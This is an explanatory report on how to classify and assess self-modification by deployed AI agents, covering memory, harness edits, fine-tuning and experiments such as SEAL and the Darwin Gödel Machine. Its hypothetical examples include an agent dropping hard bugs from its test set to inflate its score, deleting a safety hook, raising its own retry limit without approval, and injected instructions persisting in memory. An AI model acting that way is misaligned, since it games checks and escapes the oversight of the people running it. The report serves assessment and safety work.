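# How to assess self-modification by deployed AI models

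## What can change in an AI system after release

A deployed AI model is one that people or businesses already use. It usually runs alongside stored text, ordinary software and connections to other programs, and much of this can change after release. People make most of the changes, but some systems now write notes that they will read later, add tools, or edit the code that runs them. In a few experiments, a model has altered the numbers that store what it learned. Self-modification is a lasting change that an AI system chooses and makes to its own components, guided by feedback. Anyone assessing such a change first needs to know which part changed, because the parts differ greatly in who can access them and how hard a change is to undo.

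### The parts of a deployed system

An agent is a model that can carry out a task in several steps using tools such as a file editor and a terminal. A shipping company, for example, might use a coding agent to maintain its booking software. When a programmer asks why the invoice test fails on 29 February, the agent opens files, changes a line, runs the test, reads the error and tries again.

The model itself consists of weights, the numbers that store what it learned in training. Each weight sets the strength of one connection between two simple processing units, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert survey of general-purpose AI and its risks. The weights let the agent write Python, but they almost certainly contain no information about this company's invoices.

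The model gets all its information about the current job from the context window, the text it can process at one time. In this case, the window contains the programmer's request, the files opened so far and the latest test output. It usually begins with a system prompt, which gives standing instructions from the company or its software supplier, such as "never merge a change without review". The context is lost when the session ends.

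Memory is text that the agent stores and reads back in later sessions. According to Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project*, every session of the company's coding agent, Claude Code, starts with an empty context window, and two kinds of file carry knowledge between sessions. People write the first kind, which holds instructions and project rules. The model writes the second kind, based on corrections it has received and things it has found out, such as which command builds the project. Claude Code loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of these notes into every session.

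A tool is a program the agent can call. A skill is a stored procedure or piece of code that the agent can reuse in later tasks, such as a script it wrote to reset a test database.

The harness, also called a scaffold, is the code, prompts and control logic that turn a model into an agent. It assembles the context, sends it to the model, carries out any tool call the model returns, and repeats the process. It can also enforce rules, which stored text cannot. Anthropic warns that Claude treats its memory files as context, and that a customer who wants to block an action regardless of what the model decides needs a check in the harness, called a hook. Deleting a note that reads "do not touch the payments folder" therefore removes an instruction the model might not have followed, whereas deleting a hook that blocks edits to that folder removes an enforced restriction.

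The developer keeps the training pipeline outside the running system. The pipeline consists of the data, grading programs and training code that produced the weights and will produce the next version.

Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, put most of this into a compact notation. An agent at time $t$ is a pair

$$A_t = (\theta_t, \Sigma_t), \qquad \Sigma_t = (p_t, m_t, \mathcal{T}_t, g_t)$$

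where $\theta$ stands for the weights and $\Sigma$ for the scaffold, made up of prompts $p$, memory $m$, tools $\mathcal{T}$ and control logic $g$. The contents of the current session get a separate symbol, $X_t$, because they normally vanish when the task is over. A change to $X_t$ may transform how the agent behaves this afternoon, but only a change to $\theta$ or $\Sigma$ is still there tomorrow. Skills have no letter of their own in this scheme. A skill can be a tool, a workflow in a prompt, a memory entry, a piece of control logic or even a change to the weights, so the statement that an agent "learned a new skill" leaves open which part of it changed.

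### Training and answering

In training, the developer's software gives the model an example, measures the error in its output, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have made the error smaller:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{old}} - \eta \, \nabla L(\theta_{\text{old}})$$

Here $L$ is the error, $\nabla L$ is the direction in which it rises fastest, and $\eta$ is the step size. The first and largest stage, pre-training, repeats this step over billions or trillions of examples. It takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Further rounds of training then fit the model to particular uses.

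Answering, which engineers call inference, leaves out the correction step. The network takes in text and calculates a probability for each possible next fragment of a word. The software picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats the cycle. Each calculation uses the weights but doesn't change them. If the programmer corrects the agent fifty times in an afternoon, the corrections stay in the context window, and perhaps in memory, but the weights remain the same. Longer "thinking" before an answer often improves the answer, but it doesn't change the weights either. Ren and colleagues point out that the intermediate values a model holds while it processes a long text act rather like temporary weights. This helps to explain why a model can seem to learn within a conversation, though the values last only for that session.

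Developers could in principle keep training a model while it is in use, but most don't, for practical reasons. A provider usually serves one set of weights to many customers, so anything the model learned from one customer would reach all the others, including mistakes and confidential text. Training also needs a measure of success, which live work often doesn't provide. Ren and colleagues describe weight updates as slow, costly and global in their effects, and scaffold updates as typically faster and easier to reverse. Changing the weights would also mean that earlier test results no longer applied. Developers therefore tend to update a released system by training it further in batches or by connecting the model to a database of recent facts.

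### Fine-tuning and adapters

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on new examples. OpenAI's guide *Supervised fine-tuning* describes the procedure for customers. The customer prepares a file of sample requests with correct responses (at least ten, though OpenAI suggests starting with fifty), uploads it and names a base model. OpenAI's servers update the weights, which may take minutes or hours, and return a customised model with a new identifier. OpenAI also tells customers to hold back some examples to check whether the new model performs better than the base model. The shipping company could fine-tune a model on fifty past bug fixes by its best programmers, but its agent would behave no differently until somebody entered the new identifier in the harness's settings.

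Full fine-tuning may adjust every weight. An adapter is a cheaper arrangement that leaves the original weights alone and trains a small set of additional ones. The common form, the low-rank adapter, relies on a piece of matrix arithmetic. Suppose one layer of the model holds a table $W$ of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, about 16.8 million numbers. The adapter adds the product of two thin tables,

$$W' = W + BA$$

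where $B$ measures 4,096 by 8 and $A$ measures 8 by 4,096. The two together hold 65,536 numbers, some 0.4% of the original, and only those change in training. Researchers at MIT used low-rank adapters in SEAL, an experiment in which a model writes its own study material and then trains on it, according to The Brighter Side of News' *MIT researchers teach AI models to learn from their own notes*. For an assessor the attraction of an adapter is that it can sit in a separate file. Removing the file gives back the original model exactly, unless someone has merged the adapter into the main weights and kept no copy.

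### Who can reach each part

What can change after release depends largely on where the weights are stored. Many companies use a hosted model through an application programming interface (API), which lets their software send text to the provider's servers and receive text back. The weights stay on those servers. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, and a company that hosts such a model itself has the weights as files on its own disks.

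| Part | How long a change lasts | Who can normally make it |
|---|---|---|
| Context window | Until the session ends | Customer and agent |
| System prompt | Until someone edits it | Customer or harness supplier |
| Memory | Across sessions | Agent and customer |
| Skills and tools | Across sessions | Customer; the agent, where it may save files |
| Harness code | Until the next edit or update | Supplier or customer; the agent, if its permissions cover the code |
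| Weights, hosted model | Until the next update or retirement | Developer; the customer only by ordering fine-tuning |
| Weights, self-hosted model | Until someone restores a copy | Customer; the agent, if its permissions cover the files |
| Training pipeline | Affects later versions | Developer; for further training of an open model, the customer |

The last column is qualified with "normally" because what an agent can reach depends on its permissions. Coding agents often have broad permissions, since their job is to edit files. If the shipping company's agent can write to the folder that holds the harness, it can edit the harness. An API keeps the weights themselves out of reach, but ordering a fine-tuning job takes only a couple of commands and the customer's access key. An agent that had the key and could spend money could in principle order its own fine-tuning.

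Access to fine-tuning is shrinking. In May 2026, OpenAI stopped offering self-serve fine-tuning to organisations that had not used it before, and from January 6, 2027 existing customers cannot start new jobs either. Microsoft, however, extended fine-tuning on its Foundry platform for two older OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini.

A model's host can also change the weights behind an agent without the agent or the customer initiating it. OpenAI will shut down GPT-5 on December 11, 2026 and recommends GPT-6.1 Sol as the replacement. When it retires a base model, it also shuts down the models that customers fine-tuned from it. The company usually gives six months' notice for generally available models and advises customers to test representative requests on both models before switching. If the shipping company's agent suddenly improves in December, a model replacement is a more likely cause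 than anything in the agent's notes.

Self-hosting removes these limits, so the customer's own controls have to replace them. In November 2026, Jiajun Fan, Ge Liu and nine co-authors deliberately gave an open model with 27 billion weights access to those weights and a Python workspace, with training tools switched off. The model rewrote some of the weights directly, in a few hours on one graphics chip, according to The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026). A company could give a model the same access by accident, through a careless folder permission, although the model would need much more than access to edit its weights successfully.

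### From proof to testing

The idea of a machine that changes its own program is about as old as the modern computer. In *Lecture to L.M.S. Feb. 20 1947*, Alan Turing (1947) told the London Mathematical Society about a planned computer that could build an instruction and then obey it. To get out of a loop, for example, the machine would add a number to one of its own instructions, changing what that instruction did. Turing also imagined programs that modified themselves "out of all recognition" and still did worthwhile work, perhaps more efficiently than before. He compared such a machine to a pupil who has added much to his master's teaching. He wanted a machine that could learn from experience, and said that letting it alter its own instructions provided the mechanism, "but this of course does not get us very far." To learn, the machine also needs some way to tell a good alteration from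 a bad one.

Jürgen Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, proposed the strictest possible way. His Gödel machine is a theoretical program that may rewrite any part of itself, but only after it has proved that the rewrite helps. It starts with an ordinary problem-solving routine, a routine that searches for proofs, and a set of axioms describing its hardware, its own code, its environment and its goal. The goal is typically the expected total of future rewards,

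$$u = E\left[\sum_{\tau=t}^{T} r(\tau)\right]$$

from the present moment $t$ to the end of the machine's life $T$. The search produces pairs, each a candidate rewrite and an attempted proof that switching to it now yields higher $u$ than leaving the code as it is. Leaving the code alone includes going on with the search, so a valid proof also establishes that waiting for a better rewrite would not pay. The price is that the machine must pass over every improvement it cannot prove. Gödel's incompleteness theorem guarantees that some truths have no proof in a given formal system, and a real machine would run out of time or memory well before it met that limit. Nobody has built a full one.

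Today's systems test changes to themselves instead of proving them beneficial. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, argue that such proof is impossible in practice. For example, a new testing tool may help a coding agent in one set-up and confuse it in another. Their system starts with a single coding agent, whose underlying model stays fixed. In each round, an agent reads the logs of its own attempts at a benchmark (a standard set of test problems), proposes a feature, and writes it into its own code. The new version then takes the benchmark. If it runs and can still edit code, it enters an archive of possible parents for later rounds, even when its score is no better than its parent's, because a mediocre version sometimes leads to a good one. After 80 rounds, the score on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software problems, had risen from 20% to 50%.

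Replacing proof with testing made self-modification practical but weakened the guarantee. A proof would hold for every situation the axioms describe, while a benchmark score holds only for the problems in the benchmark, and anything beyond them is inference. Zhang and colleagues explicitly assume that better benchmark scores mean better coding in general, and therefore a better ability to self-modify. That seems reasonable for a coding agent, but the scores are little evidence of whether the new version is as careful with passwords as the old one.

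### The tested system and the system in use

Suppose the shipping company tested its agent in March, before giving it access to the live booking system. By September the agent has written a hundred lines of notes and a dozen scripts, and the provider has replaced the model. These changes may all be harmless, but the March results no longer describe the system in use. One bad note ("skip the permissions check, it slows the tests down") would load at the start of each new session until somebody noticed it. The developer's safety tests wouldn't catch this, because the developer never had the company's notes and scripts. Outsiders know even less about the systems that AI companies run internally, a gap that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* highlights.

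Repeated self-modification could make the problem much worse. If each version of a system helps to produce a better successor, a process called recursive self-improvement, new versions might arrive faster than anyone can examine them. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in September 2026 that this process was beginning across the industry, including at Anthropic, and argued for slowing the development of the most advanced models, according to Xataka's *La llegada de las IA con "automejora recursiva"*. He was writing about models that help to build the next generation of models inside AI laboratories, which is very different from a coding agent keeping a file of notes. Xataka adds that no company has publicly shown recursive self-improvement in the strict sense. Fan, Liu and their co-authors, whose model edited its own weights, nevertheless want a person to approve every new version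 a system makes of itself, The Rio Times reports.

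## Deciding whether a change counts as self-modification

The shipping company's agent runs on a new model, and this change is easy to classify because the provider made it and the agent had no part in the decision. The agent's notes and scripts are harder to classify because it may have drawn some from failed tests and saved others because a programmer told it to. Researchers have proposed several ways to sort such cases, usually under the term "self-evolving agents". They agree on most of the obvious examples but disagree about memory, human approval, and whether a change has to be an improvement.

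### The three-condition test

The most usable test comes from a security analysis, *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026), which requires a system to meet three conditions at the same time.

First, feedback has to direct the change. The feedback can be a numerical reward, a written critique or the outcome of a task. A harness that saves every message to a searchable archive fails this condition. The archive changes what the agent can look up later, but no step in the process distinguishes useful messages from useless ones.

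Second, the change has to persist across sessions, so that it affects behaviour even when the context window starts empty. Corrections that the agent receives in one session and loses by the next don't qualify.

Third, the agent has to decide when and what to change without a person approving each step. People may still set limits in advance, such as a list of folders the agent can write to. Lin and colleagues use this condition to exclude InstructGPT, a model that OpenAI trained with human feedback. Its training had a clear direction and a lasting effect, but people controlled it.

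Lin and colleagues describe the whole process as a repeated update. With $A_t$ for the agent at step $t$,

$$A_{t+1} = f(A_t, \tau_t, r_t)$$

where $\tau$ is the record of what the agent did and observed, $r$ is the feedback, and $f$ is the procedure that turns them into a new version. If the result would be the same whatever $r$ was, the agent is only accumulating text. If $A_{t+1}$ turns out to equal $A_t$ once the session ends, nothing has lasted. If a person has to sign off every run of $f$, the agent doesn't control it.

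The conditions suit their purpose of finding security weaknesses. A malicious instruction on a web page can normally corrupt only one session. But an agent that modifies itself may copy the instruction into its memory or build it into a tool, with no reviewer to stop it, and the instruction stays there after the attacker has gone.

Two of the conditions are less precise than they appear. Lin and colleagues count Reflexion, an agent that writes critiques of its own failed attempts, as having persistent memory. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes the same memory as a guide to later attempts at the same problem. Whether it persists "across sessions" depends on whether a second attempt at the same bug counts as a new session. For a deployed agent, the practical check is to close the session, open a new one and see whether the change is still in effect.

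Autonomy also comes in degrees. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) uses the term "loop closure" for how far a system sets its own tasks, obtains feedback, proposes and selects changes, and puts them into effect without outside help. An agent might do all of this except the last step, leaving a programmer to accept two hundred edits in a morning by pressing the same key. The programmer is formally in control, so the agent fails the third condition, although an otherwise identical agent that didn't need the keypress would meet it. An assessor therefore needs to know how the approval worked as well as whether it existed.

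### What the change reaches

Changes that meet all three conditions can range from a reminder about file names to a new way of learning. In *What Does a System Modify When It Modifies Itself?*, Koch (2026) sorts changes by how deep they go. A low-level rule shapes behaviour directly. A control rule governs other rules, including how the system revises them. A criterion is the standard the system uses to keep or reject a revision.

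In a training step, the weights are the low-level rules, the procedure that adjusts them is the mechanism of revision, and the measure of error is the criterion. An ordinary training run changes the weights but not the procedure or the criterion.

An agent's software has the same layers. Suppose the shipping company lets its agent improve its own harness, and the agent keeps a new version only if it fixes more of twenty old bugs than the last version did. Adding a note that the database needs a reset before each test run is a low-level change. Rewriting the routine that decides which lessons become notes affects every later note. If the agent drops the four hardest bugs from the set, it changes the criterion, and the share of bugs it fixes can rise even though its work is no better.

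Koch points out that a bad low-level change can damage a skill, whereas a bad change to the revision mechanism can damage the ability to notice and correct later mistakes. A new criterion raises a further difficulty because it has to be accepted under some standard. If that standard was the old criterion, the old criterion still governs what gets changed. Otherwise, the assessor has to find out what the standard was.

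Koch knows of no uncontroversial case of a current AI system revising its own criterion, and researchers generally try to prevent such revisions. The Darwin Gödel Machine rewrote its own code, but its designers chose the benchmark used to evaluate it. Under a task prompt in *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (2026), the agent must make one focused change to itself and leave the tests, the benchmark code and the logic that runs the evolution untouched. A prompt can't enforce this, so it's worth checking whether the agent has permission to write to those files.

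Koch also distinguishes what a system can represent about itself from what it can change. A harness might automatically delete the agent's oldest notes when nothing in the agent's context describes the process, so the agent as a whole changes itself without representing the change. Conversely, a model may accurately describe its own architecture, having learned about it from published papers, but be unable to alter any of its weights. Koch calls a modification reflexive only if the system's representation of itself helps cause it. An example would be an agent reading its harness code, finding a limit of three retries and raising it to ten.

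Depth and reflexivity vary independently, so a system can alter its own learning procedure blindly or describe itself at length without changing anything. An agent's own account is therefore weak evidence of whether it has modified itself. A chatbot that replies "I'll remember that" may have no memory file to write to, while a coding agent may alter a file and never mention it. Comparing the files before and after gives much better evidence. An engineer's ability to read and edit every weight of an open model doesn't matter here, because Koch treats a designer's access as separate from the system's access to itself.

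### Rival definitions

Broad definitions, such as that of Lin and colleagues, count curated memory (notes that an agent selects or distils from experience) as well as changes to code and weights. *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (Gao, Geng and colleagues, 2025) is more permissive and includes an agent that changes its weights, context, tools or structure in response to its own experience, in order to do better in future. The survey calls for a lasting effect and some learning that the agent initiates, but deliberately sets no strict threshold. It covers a range from "proto-evolution", such as revising prompts in response to feedback, to an agent that diagnoses and rebuilds itself without help, which it describes as an aspiration.

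A broad definition is useful for compiling an inventory, as when a security team wants to find every place where a system could retain a bad lesson. But if almost any change counts as self-modification, the label no longer helps anyone judge risk. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, describe AI systems as participating in their own improvement when they revise their outputs, adapt their harnesses, train on data they generated or conduct AI research. Revising an output changes no part of the system. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) starts its scale of self-improvement with choosing a stored skill for the current session, which also makes no lasting change.

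*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* partly makes up for this by grading each mechanism. It rates writing new skills as medium risk, editing the agent's own system prompt as high, and fine-tuning as very high. The grades are a reasonable starting point, but the content of a change can easily matter more than its mechanism. A one-line note to skip the permissions check could do more harm than a fine-tuning run that teaches the model a date format.

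Some definitions also require the change to help. Zhou and colleagues set four requirements for a self-evolving coding agent: the change must affect the agent itself, it must come from the agent's coding experience, the agent must reuse it, and the reuse must improve later work. The first requirement distinguishes changes to the agent from changes to the code it produces, which are commonly confused because the agent also consists partly of code. An agent that rewrites half the booking software may not have changed itself at all.

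Requiring that a change improve the agent is useful to a buyer but unsuitable for a safety assessor. Zhou and colleagues mention CTIM-Rover, an agent that carried memories from one coding task to the next and did no better than the version without them, probably because some of the memories distracted it. It would fail their fourth requirement even though it had plainly acquired a lasting memory. An agent that made itself worse would also fail, though it needs the most attention. Wei, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Agent Harness*, handle this better by using "self-evolution" for the process of change and "self-improvement" only for gains shown by a comparison.

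Unlike Lin and colleagues, Wei and colleagues count changes that a person has reviewed. Under Wei and colleagues' definition, a person may supply the feedback and even approve every revision, provided that the system constructs or selects the revisions from its own runs and can keep making more. Zhou and colleagues also allow approval. If the shipping company's agent proposes an edit to its harness and a programmer reviews it, Lin and colleagues would exclude the case and Wei and colleagues would include it. Each definition suits its purpose, since Lin and colleagues are looking for changes that nobody checked and Wei and colleagues are looking for systems that learn. Recording the case as "proposed by the agent, approved by a programmer" keeps information that a yes or no would lose.

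There are at least two narrow definitions of self-modification. One counts only changes to the model's weights. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* leans toward this definition when it calls the self-improvement of Voyager, an agent that wrote its own skills for Minecraft, "bounded" because the skills were stored in a library outside the model. This definition suits a provider whose safety tests covered one set of weights, but it leaves out most of what researchers now build. Of the 108 methods that Zhou and colleagues classified, 14 mainly change weights, and the other 94 mainly change memory, skills, tools, context or the organisation of the agent. The definition would also leave out an agent that deleted its own safety hook.

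Some people use an even stricter definition. The forum post *What do people mean by "recursive self-improvement"?* describes a "hard" form in which an AI does more than change the numerical values of its weights. For example, it could replace part of its own design while keeping the same memories and goals. A model that only retrained itself would meet the definition based on weights but not this one.

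Under the other narrow version, the system must have changed its procedure for improving. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) attributes the idea to Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, who defined recursive self-improvement as self-improvement that expands the capacity to improve. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) turns this into the practical question of whether a change that the system keeps alters how it produces its next improvement.

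A robot learning to grasp, an example from *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026), shows the difference. If the robot practises and retains a better grip, it has gained a skill. If it also finds that it has too little experience of objects slipping, revises how it collects practice, and uses the revised method in later training, it has changed the process that produces its skills. Zhao (2026), in *Predict Before You Modify*, reports a software agent that does something similar. Before the agent tests a change to itself, a predictor forecasts the effect on individual tasks, and the agent can revise the change in response. After the test, the agent uses the real results to improve the predictor, so its later changes come from a different procedure than its earlier ones.

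This version is the right one for asking whether one improvement could help produce the next. It also helps avoid mistaking repeated optimisation for recursive improvement. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI: A Survey* (Wu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) notes that repeated optimisation alone does not establish recursive improvement. For example, an agent could edit its harness a hundred times using the same fixed procedure. As a general definition, this version misses too much, again including the agent that deletes its safety hook. For deployed systems, the three-condition test is the better default, with Koch's levels used to describe how deep a change goes.

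### Ten cases

The verdicts below apply the three conditions and treat the whole agent, including its model, harness, memory and tools, as the system in question.

| Case | Self-modification? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Learning within one chat | No | The lesson disappears with the context window |
| Append-only memory | No | The harness saves everything, so feedback doesn't direct the change |
| Curated memory | Yes | The agent selects lessons from experience and reads them in later sessions |
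| A customer's fine-tuning job | No | The customer picks the examples and orders the training |
| A developer retraining on user data | No | The developer decides what the model learns and when |
| An agent writing a skill | Yes, if the agent decides to keep it and can reuse it | The skill adds to what the agent can do in later tasks |
| An agent editing its harness | Yes, if the edit takes effect without a person's approval | The new code runs in later sessions |
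| An agent fine-tuning the model it runs on | Yes, once it switches itself to the new weights | Until then it has only produced another model |
| A model editing another model | Usually no | The editor stays the same, unless both models belong to one agent |
| A model helping to build its successor | No | The deployed model stays as it was |

Each verdict applies to a single change, and one file can contain several kinds of change. If a programmer types "remember that we release on Thursdays", the agent writes the note but the programmer chose its content, so it doesn't count as self-modification. The next line may be a lesson the agent drew from three failed releases, which does count.

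Skills need similar scrutiny. A script that the programmer asked for is ordinary work, even if the agent reuses it. Ren and colleagues also separate object-level skills, which act on the task, from meta-level skills, which act on the agent. A script that resets the test database is object-level, while a routine that rewrites the agent's prompts is meta-level and needs closer attention because each use can modify the agent again.

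The fine-tuning rows can involve exactly the same command to the provider's servers. A customer who chooses the examples and starts the job is modifying the agent. But the agent initiates the change if it gathers its own failed attempts, decides they are worth training on and starts the job itself.

Retraining on user data is not self-modification under Koch's rule, even though the model's own conversations supply the material, because an external trainer makes the change. Gao and colleagues similarly call learning "passive" if only outside data or an outside schedule triggers it. The answer would still be "no" if a developer automated the process so that the model retrained every night on the day's ratings and no one looked at the result, because the model still wouldn't be choosing anything. But the lack of review would be just as worrying as in an agent that edits itself, so a "no" in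 the table should never be treated as a judgement about safety.

### Which "self"?

Several of these verdicts would change if the system were defined differently. Koch therefore insists that anyone who discusses self-modification state the system's boundary and use the same one in every example.

Philosophers have compared candidates for the self while asking a different question, which is what entity associated with a language model, if any, could have a mind. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) reviews them. One candidate is the model, meaning the abstract function defined by its architecture and weights. A model in this sense cannot modify itself, because different weights make a different model. Another is the virtual instance, the model as it runs in a single conversation. An instance can write a note, but the instance ends with the conversation, so only its successors can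 use the note. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, favours an entity tied to a thread of conversational memory, which can survive a switch of models partway through a conversation but is still tied to that conversation. Hardware is also a poor candidate, because one chip may serve many conversations at once, and successive steps of one conversation may run in different cities.

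Whatever their merits as candidates for a mind, these entities are poor units for assessing lasting changes. The agent is a good one because it continues from session to session while its parts change, and because a company can test it, restrict it and restore it from a backup.

A persona, the character that a model adopts in conversation, is a more serious rival. Beckmann and Butlin think that two persona-based views are among the strongest candidates. They cite experiments in which fine-tuning on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, led models to adopt a broadly "evil" persona in unrelated contexts. A change that involves little training data can therefore have a large effect on character. An assessor concerned with how an assistant treats people should compare its persona before and after the change, but can't tell from the persona who made the change.

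Product names probably cause the most confusion. "GPT" and "Claude" each refer to a series of models, so a claim that Claude improves itself may mean only that one version helped engineers build the next. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) notes that the "self" in recursive self-improvement is purely structural, meaning that AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) adds that recursive improvement need not involve one AI rewriting itself, since it can happen through a system of people, AI agents, automated tests and computers.

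Self-modification and recursive self-improvement can therefore happen separately. AI-assisted research inside companies could accelerate while every deployed model stayed unchanged, and a coding agent could rewrite its notes daily for years without contributing to a successor. Yudkowsky already listed the two separately when he described a "seed AI" as one designed for self-understanding, self-modification and recursive self-improvement (quoted in *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement*, 2026).

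Widening the boundary to include the developer's staff and training pipeline can make the successor case count as self-modification, but by that standard every software company that has released an update has modified itself. Koch objects that a wider boundary changes the subject and shows nothing new about the smaller system inside it. Describing a research department's work as the act of a deployed model is an overstated account, meaning one that claims more independence, permanence or growth than the evidence shows.

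When the editor and the edited system differ, the assessor can draw the smallest boundary that contains both whatever chose the change and the part that changed, leaving people outside it. The change counts as self-modification if the changed part contributes to the editor's later work. Suppose the shipping company's agent uses a large model to plan and a small one to summarise error logs, and the large model decides to fine-tune the small one. The agent has modified itself, because its planning will now rely on different summaries, even though the large model's weights haven't changed. If the small model instead answers customers' questions on another company's website, the agent has done machine-learning work without modifying itself.

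The same reasoning applies to experiments in which a model writes its own training material. Ren and colleagues distinguish systems that edit their own components directly from systems that generate a signal, such as examples or scores, for a separate training program to use. When a separate program does the training, only the model and the program together count as having modified themselves, and only if the model's output determined what the program taught it.

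### The assessor's record

Five entries are enough to classify most changes, and they remain useful to a reader who prefers another definition. The first should name the system as well as the part, and say whether the change reached a low-level rule, a control rule or a criterion. The last should say where a person was involved and what that person could see. "Unknown" is an acceptable entry, particularly for the signal, which agents often don't log. For the agent that raised its own retry limit, the record might look like this:

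| Question | Entry |
|---|---|
| What changed? | The booking agent's harness: retry limit raised from 3 to 10 (a control rule) |
| Who chose it? | The agent; no programmer had asked for it |
| On what signal? | Eleven test runs that failed three times and passed on a later manual attempt |
| For how long? | Every session since 12 September, until someone restores the old file |
| With whose approval? | Nobody's; the system prompt asks for review, but no hook enforces it |

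## Examining changes to the model's weights

A change to a model's weights is a list of numbers, often millions of them, and nobody can reliably tell from the list how the new model will behave. The booking agent's new retry limit, by contrast, is one line of code that a programmer can understand at a glance. With weights, it is easier to find out how the change was made than what it will do. The model may have contributed only conversations that its developer used for training, or it may have written the training examples, run a whole training job, or calculated new values and written them directly into the weights file. An assessor needs to establish which choices the model made and which ones people had already made for it.

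### Retraining on user interactions

Some developers use data on what users do to train the next version of a model. Cursor, which makes a code editor, described a fast version of this process in September 2025. Its Tab model suggests the programmer's next edit. The company releases a version, takes an hour or two to record which suggestions users accept, trains on the results and releases the next version.

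Users' reactions steer the training, but only through a reward that the company defined. In Cursor's own illustration, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and making no suggestion earns nothing. If $p$ is the chance that the programmer accepts, the expected reward for making a suggestion is

$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

so the model learns to hold back unless it has at least a one-in-four chance of success. With two different numbers, the same users would have produced a chattier or a quieter model. Cursor reported that the retrained model made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate.

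The model influences its own training material here, since users can only react to what it suggests. The company controls everything else: the reward, the choice of data, the timetable and the decision to release. So this isn't self-modification, but a customer may not realize the model has changed if the provider keeps the same identifier after retraining. Customers may want to ask whether an identifier always refers to the same weights.

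### Training data written by the model

SEAL, the MIT experiment in which a model trains on material it wrote itself, lets the model decide more. Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, call the model's output a self-edit. A self-edit consists of training examples, settings for the training software, or both. The software then calculates the new weights in the usual way.

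SEAL has two loops, one inside the other. In the inner loop, the model reads a passage and writes a self-edit, $SE$. A program fine-tunes a copy of the model on it with a low-rank adapter,

$$\theta' = \text{SFT}(\theta, SE)$$

where SFT stands for supervised fine-tuning. The updated copy then answers questions about the passage without seeing it. Given a page of new customs rules, for example, the model might write out a dozen separate consequences of those rules, and the copy that trained on them would have to answer from its weights alone.

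The outer loop teaches the model to write better self-edits. The model writes several for each passage, and the software trains and tests a separate copy of the model for each one. A self-edit that raises the copy's score gets a reward of 1, and the others get 0. The software then fine-tunes the model on the rewarded self-edits, which makes it more likely to write similar ones. On the question-answering task, only the best self-edit in each group got the reward. Zweiger and colleagues first tried two more elaborate reinforcement learning methods, but the training was unstable.

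In Koch's terms, the inner loop makes low-level changes and the outer loop changes how the model produces them. An assessor should therefore check which loop still runs after release. A company could run both in the laboratory but ship only the inner one. Its customers' copies would then learn new facts but would not be rewarded for getting better at learning them.

The researchers ran the question-answering test on an open model with 7 billion weights. They used passages that the model could understand, but it could not answer questions about them from memory.

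| Training material | Correct, one passage | Correct, 200 passages together |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| The passage itself | 33.5% | 32.2% |
| Passage plus the model's notes, before the outer loop | 39.7% | 41.0% |
| Passage plus notes by GPT-4.1, a much larger model | 46.3% | 39.4% |
| Passage plus the model's notes, after the outer loop (SEAL) | 47.0% | 43.8% |

About half of the single-passage gain came from having the model write notes at all, and the rest came from the outer loop. With 200 passages, the outer loop added less than three points. Two rounds of it were enough to outperform GPT-4.1's notes, and further rounds brought diminishing returns.

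The puzzle test used tasks from ARC, a benchmark of abstract grid puzzles in which each task shows a few examples and asks for the answer to a new case. The model, which had 1 billion weights, chose from a menu of ways to create more examples, such as rotating or flipping the grids, and of settings for the learning rate and the number of passes over the data. After the outer loop, 72.5% of its self-edits led to a correct answer, compared with 20% before. The test covered only eight tasks with five self-edits each, so 72.5% means 29 successes out of 40, and the researchers had picked tasks that they knew the model could solve with the right settings. A configuration designed by people scored 100%.

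People had therefore made many of the important choices. They wrote the instruction to list implications of the passage, built the tools on the puzzle menu, and supplied the questions and answers that determined the reward. Zweiger and colleagues report similar gains from other instructions, such as asking for a rewrite or for questions and answers. They also think that a model with enough computing power might find the best format without guidance. For passages that come without questions, they propose that the model could write its own. This proposal deserves closer scrutiny because the model would then help set the criterion it uses to select which changes to keep.

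SEAL can also forget earlier material as it learns new material. When the researchers gave the model a series of passages, with a new self-edit for each, its scores on earlier passages gradually fell, though they did not collapse. The training did not reward the model for retaining old material, so better results may be possible. For now, a deployed system that learned this way could forget the customs rules it learned in January after being trained on new ones in June.

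The other obstacle is the amount of computation required. Testing one self-edit takes 30 to 45 seconds because the software has to fine-tune and examine a whole model. A training round of 50 passages with five self-edits each needs 250 such tests, which take two to three hours if run one after another. That is practical for a small model, but a large one would require far more computation.

### Training jobs run by an agent

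A coding agent can take over most of what the SEAL researchers did by hand. It can look for data, choose a training method, write the code, start the job, read the results and try again. An optimiser still calculates each new weight, using the data and method the agent chose.

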